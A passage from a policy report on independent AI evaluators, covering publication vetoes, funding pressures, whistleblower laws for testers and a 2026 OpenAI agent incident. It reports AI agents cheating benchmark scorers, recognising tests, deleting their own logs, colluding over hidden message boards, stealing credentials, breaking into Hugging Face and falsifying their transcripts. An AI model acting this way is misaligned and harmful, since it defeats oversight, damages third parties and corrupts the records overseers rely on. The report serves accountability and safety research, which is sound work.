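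The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, again included six questions on outside testing before release. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies graded answered the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute issued new grades in July 2026 and concluded that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic ranked first with a C+. A company's overall grade reflects many things besides its publication terms, so an evaluator still needs to read the publication clause before signing an agreement.

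METR obtained better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start running without the company's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop.

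According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), OpenAI and three of its competitors had no right to approve the public report, but they decided which of their private information METR could disclose. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. So all four companies were willing to accept publication without a veto at least once.

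The companies had other ways to limit what readers learned. Any company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information. A company that disliked the emerging findings could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen only the names of those that stayed. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

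### The standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

Evaluators have tried to improve their position by agreeing on terms in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations, at its launch event, with scheduled speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and other organisations. The standard sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside tests. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. According to NPR, it also warns that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

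SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has described how it follows the standard. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and writes its own public reports. In each report, it discloses who paid, which versions of the model it could use, and whether its access was too limited for a proper assessment. Developers see the report in advance to point out confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio withholds something, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

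When results are suitable for publication, SecureBio also releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This would help an evaluator who disagrees with a system card's summary.

The approval clause that OpenAI published would give the company the power that SecureBio rules out. SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models, so it may have negotiated a better contract, or it may be relying on OpenAI not to use its veto. AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it, so a developer that dislikes the conditions can hire someone else, at least until enough evaluators insist on them. Government guidance has the same weakness. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default, but an evaluator can't follow that advice if the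 contract forbids it.

### How evaluators signal doubt

Even under an approval clause, an evaluator can show readers how far to trust its conclusions. METR opens some reports with a note on independence, which says that OpenAI required review and approval. It also identifies the claims it had to take on trust. In November 2025, METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, posed little risk of the kinds it had examined. It listed the assurances behind this conclusion, such as OpenAI's statement that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and said it had not independently verified them.

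One entry in the list concerns METR's forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. Its only detail is that OpenAI had "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". Readers can see from this that the forecast partly depends on information they can't judge.

An evaluator can also describe what it left out of a published report. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on METR's behalf, in response to a reader's question. METR had removed details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent to the company. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. A list like this is more useful than a general statement that a report contains redactions, because readers can ask about a particular gap.

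METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not trust. It had tried to measure the length of software task, based on how long a human would take, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR reported all three and told readers that none was a robust measurement. OpenAI reviewed and approved the report even though METR admitted in it that a major test had failed to give a clear answer.

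In February 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's list of assessments includes the sentence "We declined to provide any formal assessment" for that model. According to the system card, the reason was that the model too often recognised that it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason, so Apollo could have learned little from good behaviour about how the model acts elsewhere.

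Apollo had already found strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but that time it reported results. Anthropic (2026) examined the same problem in its own alignment tests of Opus 4.6 and released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo. Five weeks later, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging work. METR assessed Anthropic's written case, so its review was not a substitute for the tests that Apollo had been unable to interpret.

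Readers who knew only that Apollo had been given Opus 4.6 might have assumed that the model passed. Apollo's refusal corrected that impression, though it does not show that the model was dangerous. A refusal can inform readers only if someone publishes it, and an evaluator who withdraws from a test under a strict NDA may be unable to explain why, or even to mention that the test took place.

### How money and access restrain evaluators

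An evaluator may hold back without any threat from a developer. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator with salaries to pay still wants the next contract. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and refuses money for other work. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but it uses the free access it gets from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

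An evaluator that turns down developers' money still depends on them for access. METR names five developers with which it has tried out risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An accountant with 200 clients can lose one over an unwelcome report and stay in business. If METR lost one of those five, it could not find another company that makes the same models.

METR has been unusually open about how this affects its work. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it acknowledged that the need for good working relationships had influenced its decision to let companies leave silently. It also had "a relatively high bar" for disputing redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

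METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might leave out a weak claim about any company. But many small decisions could all favour the developer, and readers would find this hard to detect because each one might look reasonable on its own.

Personal ties add to the pressure. METR disclosed in one report that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees, according to NPR. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. A ban on all such ties might leave too few qualified people.

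Some reformers want to separate payment from the choice of evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats this as a central part of financial independence, and considers separately how to collect and distribute the money. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable to support the field. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding.

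With such a fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on pleasing one company. But if the forum also chose who received the money, evaluators might worry about offending the whole industry. Each developer would still decide who could test its unreleased models, and could still ask for a veto over the report.

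## 2025 and 2026: Which whistleblower laws cover people who are not employees

Contracts that silence AI workers became a public issue in 2024. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to drop such promises and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. In July, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before approaching regulators.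 OpenAI denied ever trying to block such reports and published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

Legislators responded mostly by protecting employees. Each whistleblower law defines who may report, which concerns count, whom they may tell, and what they can claim if someone retaliates. External testers can fall outside any of these definitions, and whether they are covered often depends on the country and the kind of contract.

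### Two US rules that limit what an NDA can do

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, an NDA to prevent such contact. The person does not have to be an employee. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million because it had asked customers to sign agreements that kept them from approaching the SEC on their own initiative. The SEC has also penalised privately owned companies, so being private does not exempt a developer.

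Securities law mostly concerns what companies tell investors. In tests by Fennel, the invented evaluation organisation, a coding agent deleted the record of its actions in 45 of 300 trials. If the developer told investors that outside testers had found no serious faults, an SEC rule would let a Fennel employee report this to the SEC despite the NDA. The rule would not cover her if she sent the same results to a newspaper, and she could not sue under it, because only the SEC enforces it.

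The trade-secret immunity in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code covers more kinds of wrongdoing. It protects any individual, paid or unpaid, from liability under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects people who include the secret in court papers filed under seal. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't loses the right to some damages and legal fees if it later sues someone it didn't notify.

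The officials have to be American, so the immunity doesn't cover a report to the EU's AI Office. The section also has no provision on breach of contract, so a developer could leave trade secrets out of its lawsuit and sue over the NDA instead, although a court might refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime. The immunity doesn't excuse a tester who broke anti-hacking law to get the information.

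### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The Act defines a covered employee as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have included them. Transformer noted that SB 53 also set a higher threshold than SB 1047 for the information that people may disclose.

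The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the developer who has authority over her or the power to investigate. If the developer retaliates, she can ask a court for an injunction and recover her legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to how the developer treated her, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

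A paid consultant may still be able to argue that they count as an employee under SB 53. The law's whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, which presumes that someone who works for pay is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A developer might struggle to show that testing its own models does, although the code has exceptions for some professionals and for contracts between businesses. The presumption doesn't cover unpaid red teamers.

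New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours but has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is more useful to testers because it has covered individual independent contractors since 2022. It protects them if they report a practice of their employer that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful violations, punitive damages. An employee of Fennel would have little protection under section 740, because the dangerous practice would be the developer's rather than their employer's.

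Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315, on the most capable AI models. Such laws can help whistleblowers indirectly. If a law requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident, failing to do so is a violation, and general whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations. But Illinois's general whistleblower law, like California's, mainly protects employees.

In January 2025, New Jersey's Assembly passed a resolution urging developers to offer a safe harbour to external researchers who identify flaws, according to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025). The resolution isn't binding, so researchers can't enforce it.

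### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A pending federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect paid contractors throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays "any compensation" for the person's work. A red teamer who receives nothing of value therefore has no employer under the bill. One who gets free use of a model could argue that this counts as compensation.

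The bill covers two kinds of concern. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. This would include weak protection of a model's files but not an ordinary jailbreak, which doesn't give anyone the model. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The person raising the concern only has to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions.

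Protected reports include those made to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, and people at the whistleblower's own employer who can deal with the problem. A consultant paid by the developer is therefore protected if she reports her concern to the developer's managers. A Fennel employee who emails the same managers is not protected for that email, because her employer is Fennel, not the developer. She would be protected if she told her supervisor at Fennel or wrote to Congress.

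Even then, the bill would mainly stop Fennel from punishing her. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators' staff are neither employees nor contractors of the developer they want to report. Many evaluation organisations also test in unpaid partnerships. The researchers, who work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative and another nonprofit, support the bill but want it to cover anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to companies that can influence a tester's work through a contract.

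Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. A whistleblower who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. These remedies suit a salaried engineer better than a tester. If a consultant lost a 60-hour testing campaign at $100 an hour, and a court treated the fee as back pay, she would receive $12,000 plus interest and any other damages. The bill also lists blacklisting as a form of retaliation, which may matter more to her than the money.

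No contract, including an NDA, could waive these rights. But the bill doesn't forbid companies from writing intimidating NDAs, and a tester who reads one and never consults a lawyer may stay silent anyway. Gitau and colleagues therefore recommend a ban on such NDAs, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, that would apply even if nobody had yet tried to report anything.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The attempt did not produce a law, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its supporters can reintroduce it.

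### The European Union's conditions for going public

The EU protects a wider range of testers. Its Whistleblower Directive, 2019/1937, covers people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that came into force in July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not move this date.

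The directive also protects organisations connected to the whistleblower through work, so it would cover Fennel as well as its employee. It forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract for goods or services early. It is less certain that a developer would be retaliating if it didn't offer Fennel its next model, since Fennel may have had no right to that model.

A tester qualifies for protection if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information they report is true and concerns a breach. A breach can be unlawful conduct or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A tester who thinks a developer has ignored a serious danger can therefore often report a breach of one of these duties.

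The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the European Commission, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

Article 15 of the directive sets the conditions for going public. Suppose the directive already applies, and a Fennel employee in Dublin believes that the developer broke the AI Act when it released the coding agent on 23 March.

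1. She can report internally first, but she may go straight to the authorities. An organisation with an internal channel has seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to give feedback on what it has done.
2. She chooses the AI Office and reports on 25 March. It should acknowledge her report by 1 April.
3. The AI Office then has until 1 July to tell her what action it has taken or plans to take. In justified cases it can take until 1 October.
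4. If there has been no appropriate action by the deadline, she may publish and keep her protection.

By 1 July, the agent would have been on sale for 100 days. She can publish without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to work, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence.

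If she meets these conditions and reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, she is not liable for breaking her NDA or disclosing trade secrets. If she then suffers harm and sues, the person who caused the harm must prove there was another good reason for it. No contract can waive these rights. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

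These rights depend on the national laws that implement the directive, and they are harder to use from outside the EU. If a developer in California drops a tester there because she wrote to the AI Office, she would first have to persuade a European court that it could hear her case.

### The United Kingdom's tests for wider disclosure

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects "workers", who include employees, agency staff and many people who contract to do work personally. It generally leaves out volunteers and people who run their own business and serve the company as a client, so a paid consultant's protection depends on how she works.

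Workers can report that someone is endangering a person's health or safety, or is likely to, without alleging that anyone broke the law. They must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. They may tell their employer, a lawyer, a regulator on an official list, or another organisation if it is mainly responsible for the problem. A Fennel employee in London could therefore take a safety concern to the developer, a disclosure that the US bill would not protect.

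A worker who wants to tell the press or the public has to meet stricter tests. She must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three conditions: she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a listed regulator; she reasonably expects retaliation if she reports to either; or no listed regulator covers the matter and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence. If the problem is exceptionally serious, she doesn't have to meet any of these three conditions.

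When an employment tribunal decides whether a worker's disclosure was reasonable, it considers whom she told, how serious the problem was and how anyone responded to earlier reports. It must also consider whether she broke a duty of confidentiality that her employer owes to someone else. An evaluator's NDA with a developer creates such a duty, so going to the press is riskier for the evaluator's employees than for someone whose employer has only its own secrets to protect.

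The Act voids any term in a worker's agreement with her employer that would stop her from making a protected disclosure. This covers a gagging clause in her employment contract with Fennel, but not Fennel's NDA with the developer. If Fennel dismisses or mistreats her for a protected disclosure, a tribunal can award uncapped compensation. She would usually have no claim against the developer, unless she worked there under an arrangement that made her its worker too.

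### How the laws apply to four testers

The table applies to testers who report a concern about the developer, meet the law's other conditions and are in a place the law covers. The consultant works for the developer as an individual.

| Law | Unpaid red teamer | Paid consultant | Evaluator's employee | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, for contact with the SEC | Yes, for contact with the SEC | Yes, for contact with the SEC | Yes, for contact with the SEC |
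| Trade-secret immunity, section 1833(b) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | No | Only if legally an employee | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No, unless free access counts as compensation | Yes | Against the evaluator, but probably not the developer | No |
| EU directive | Probably, as a volunteer | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, unless the testing is part of their work |
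| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | No | Only if legally a worker | Against the evaluator, and seldom the developer | No |

The two rules that protect everyone only remove certain legal threats. Neither gives a tester a way to rejoin a red team or recover an account. The EU directive comes closest to covering all four people, but it probably excludes a hobbyist who tests a chatbot at home, because that person did not learn of the breach through work.

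### Dangers that break no law

Many of the dangers that AI testers look for involve no illegal conduct. When Labenz worried in 2022 that OpenAI had no adequate plan for controlling its next model, no US statute required the company to have one. "A Right to Warn" objects that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks its signers feared were unregulated.

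Legal protection for reporting Fennel's 45 failures would depend heavily on how each law is worded. No US federal statute specifically forbids a company from selling an agent that deletes its own records, so a report about the deletions alone might not qualify for the trade-secret immunity. SB 53 would require evidence of a catastrophic risk or a breach of its transparency rules. In the UK, a Fennel employee would have to connect the deletions to a danger to health or safety, or to another kind of wrongdoing on the statutory list. New York's law has a broader standard of danger, but it doesn't cover a Fennel employee who reports on another company.

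The federal bill tries to close the gap by covering a developer's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. Gitau and colleagues think this wording would weaken the protection, because it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and a company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. The developer in the Fennel example retrained its agent and cut the failure rate from 15% to 3%. It could argue that this was an appropriate response, and that an employee who reported the remaining failures was therefore not protected.

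Under the bill's reasonable-belief standard, she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, but she would still have to persuade a court that her belief was reasonable when nobody knows what an adequate response looks like. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the phrase and protecting any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees already does.

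They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Without that change, someone could tell Congress that a developer had violated SB 53 and get no federal protection unless the same conduct also posed a qualifying danger.

### The case against broader protection

Companies worry that broad whistleblower laws would let people release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Anthropic eventually backed SB 1047 but criticised the bill's whistleblower provisions in its letter of support, according to Transformer. An evaluator may have seen several competitors' unreleased models, so one careless disclosure could damage more than one company. The pending federal bill largely avoids this risk because it protects reports to officials and within the employer, but not publication. Congress also granted immunity for confidential disclosure of trade secrets to officials a decade ago, in section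 1833(b).

A stronger objection to protecting people who go public is that they might reveal dangerous information. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if earlier reports had failed, reporting was futile, or the danger was imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information, but a tester's working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon may not be classified. A better exclusion would also cover details that the public does not need in order to understand the danger. The EU directive similarly protects only what the person reasonably thought was necessary to reveal the breach.

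Federal employees already have some protection for going directly to the public, although Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States. Their description is true of most private-sector law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from certain flights. Congress would be extending an existing idea to a new group, many of whom have access to commercially valuable secrets.

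Unfounded claims are a particular concern with outside testers, who might sincerely report that a developer had ignored a flaw its engineers were already repairing. If every such tester could sue when they weren't invited back, developers might invite fewer people. The reasonable-belief standard screens out some weak claims but not honest mistakes. Nobody has measured whether broader protection would reduce invitations, and the EU's AI rules have not applied long enough to answer the question.

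One of the proposed amendments would increase this risk. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report. That rule suits permanent employees, but many testing campaigns last only days or weeks, so a tester's access would often end within 90 days whatever she reported. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the campaign ended on schedule. Legislators could avoid the problem by excluding from the presumption any access that expires on a date agreed in advance.

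The precedents favour covering evaluators' employees in some form. Federal law already protects staff of government contractors who report wrongdoing, although the government doesn't employ them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, but for years officials read it narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, they dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors. A court might read the AI bill as broadly, but testers can't count on that when deciding whether to speak.

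Limiting the new protection to people who have non-public access under a written agreement would address much of the concern about frivolous lawsuits, but independent testers would still have at most a developer's voluntary safe harbour.

### Whether Congress could displace the state laws

No comprehensive federal AI law had displaced the state provisions by early December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could preempt these laws by passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject.

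In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined protections for employee whistleblowers with a three-year limit on state regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The two representatives later split the draft into separate bills.

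The FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risks, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that generally applicable laws would survive. New York's section 740 should therefore be safe. SB 53's whistleblower provisions appear to fall outside those three subjects, though they are not generally applicable because they apply only to AI developers.

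SB 53's whistleblower protections could still become much weaker if federal law displaced the act's transparency rules. The protections cover Californian employees who report either a breach of those rules or a catastrophic risk. Without the rules, they would cover only reports of catastrophic risk, unless the state also protected reports about the federal replacement.

Trahan has since moved away from broad preemption. On 19 November she published a summary of changes that would preserve state laws more protective than the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers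 in January.

Other proposals go further. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic also circulated a federal bill that would bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin opposes the bill and argues that it would retroactively undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the preemption provisions. Wiblin doesn't discuss whistleblowers, but under the bill, SB 53's protection for reporting transparency violations would again have little left to cover.

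## July to December 2026: The Hugging Face investigation, the OpenAI dismissals and embedded assessors

Whistleblower laws help people who already know something worth reporting, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and its outside testers argued mostly about how much the testers could learn. The company let three outsiders investigate a serious incident and then promised others wider access. It also dismissed three employees who had worked closely with the investigators. In November it announced terms that many safety researchers considered much narrower than what it had promised.

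### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well AI agents could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026). Agents also gained administrator access to systems inside OpenAI. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

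### Six days with OpenAI's records

The outside investigation began eight days after that disclosure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain how they worked and what they could not establish in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked under a contract with METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening, expecting to spend two days at its offices.

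OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the set, and it invited them back on 5 and 6 August. Their second draft pointed out gaps, so OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and supplied a much larger set. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

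Outsiders who see only the files a company has picked can't tell what it left out. To check for missing files, Wijk and colleagues chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts lacked small parts. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have had less than a quarter of these transcripts.

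The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder reported that METR had wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

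METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators needed this help because, at one minute per item, reading the message board alone would have taken three people about 49 eight-hour days. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the records.

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no lies but did find mistakes. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials and gave an innocent description of its change to a private Hugging Face project. Greenblatt wrote in August that such output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The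 transcripts were not fully reliable either, since agents had falsified some of the actions in at least 96 of them.

### What OpenAI could keep out of the report

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark, ExploitGym, had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a reasonable question, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way.

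The agreement excluded most questions about OpenAI's own conduct, including its safeguards, its internal inquiry and its plans for preventing another attack. The investigators also did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, or the intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Their report is therefore strong evidence about how the agents behaved over a few days, but it cannot show whether OpenAI should have noticed the problem two months earlier.

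Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the investigators to print 30 of them word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. They worked with the company on the wording that marks each redaction. According to a statement at the front of the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. If the two sides had not agreed on how to describe an important omission, the statement would have included a warning that something was missing.

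OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets. Wijk and colleagues say they made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In June, by contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report affected neither the report's conclusions nor its tone. The investigators also knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

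The investigators' report appeared on 26 August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its own technical report the same week. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their assignment did not include checking its claims. Readers who saw both reports could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

METR and Redwood had a second arrangement with OpenAI that summer, with worse publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and required them to use its devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while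 the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit had verified the repairs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

Both summer projects were short and narrow. In September, developers began to promise more lasting access. Leaders of AI companies called for pacing the development of the most capable models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with what Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, calls "employee-level access". On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, offering "employee-like access".

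Neither phrase specifies which employee the evaluator should resemble. A junior engineer may see little of a secret training run, while a senior safety researcher may see most of it. But almost any employee can message a colleague without asking permission and follow up a surprising answer with someone on another team.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Evaluators usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before its public release. That risk depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn by questioning the finished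 model.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. In October, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, ideally including the training code. These documents are a fairer standard for judging OpenAI's later terms than Altman's two-word phrase, because they specify what evaluators thought they needed.

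### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

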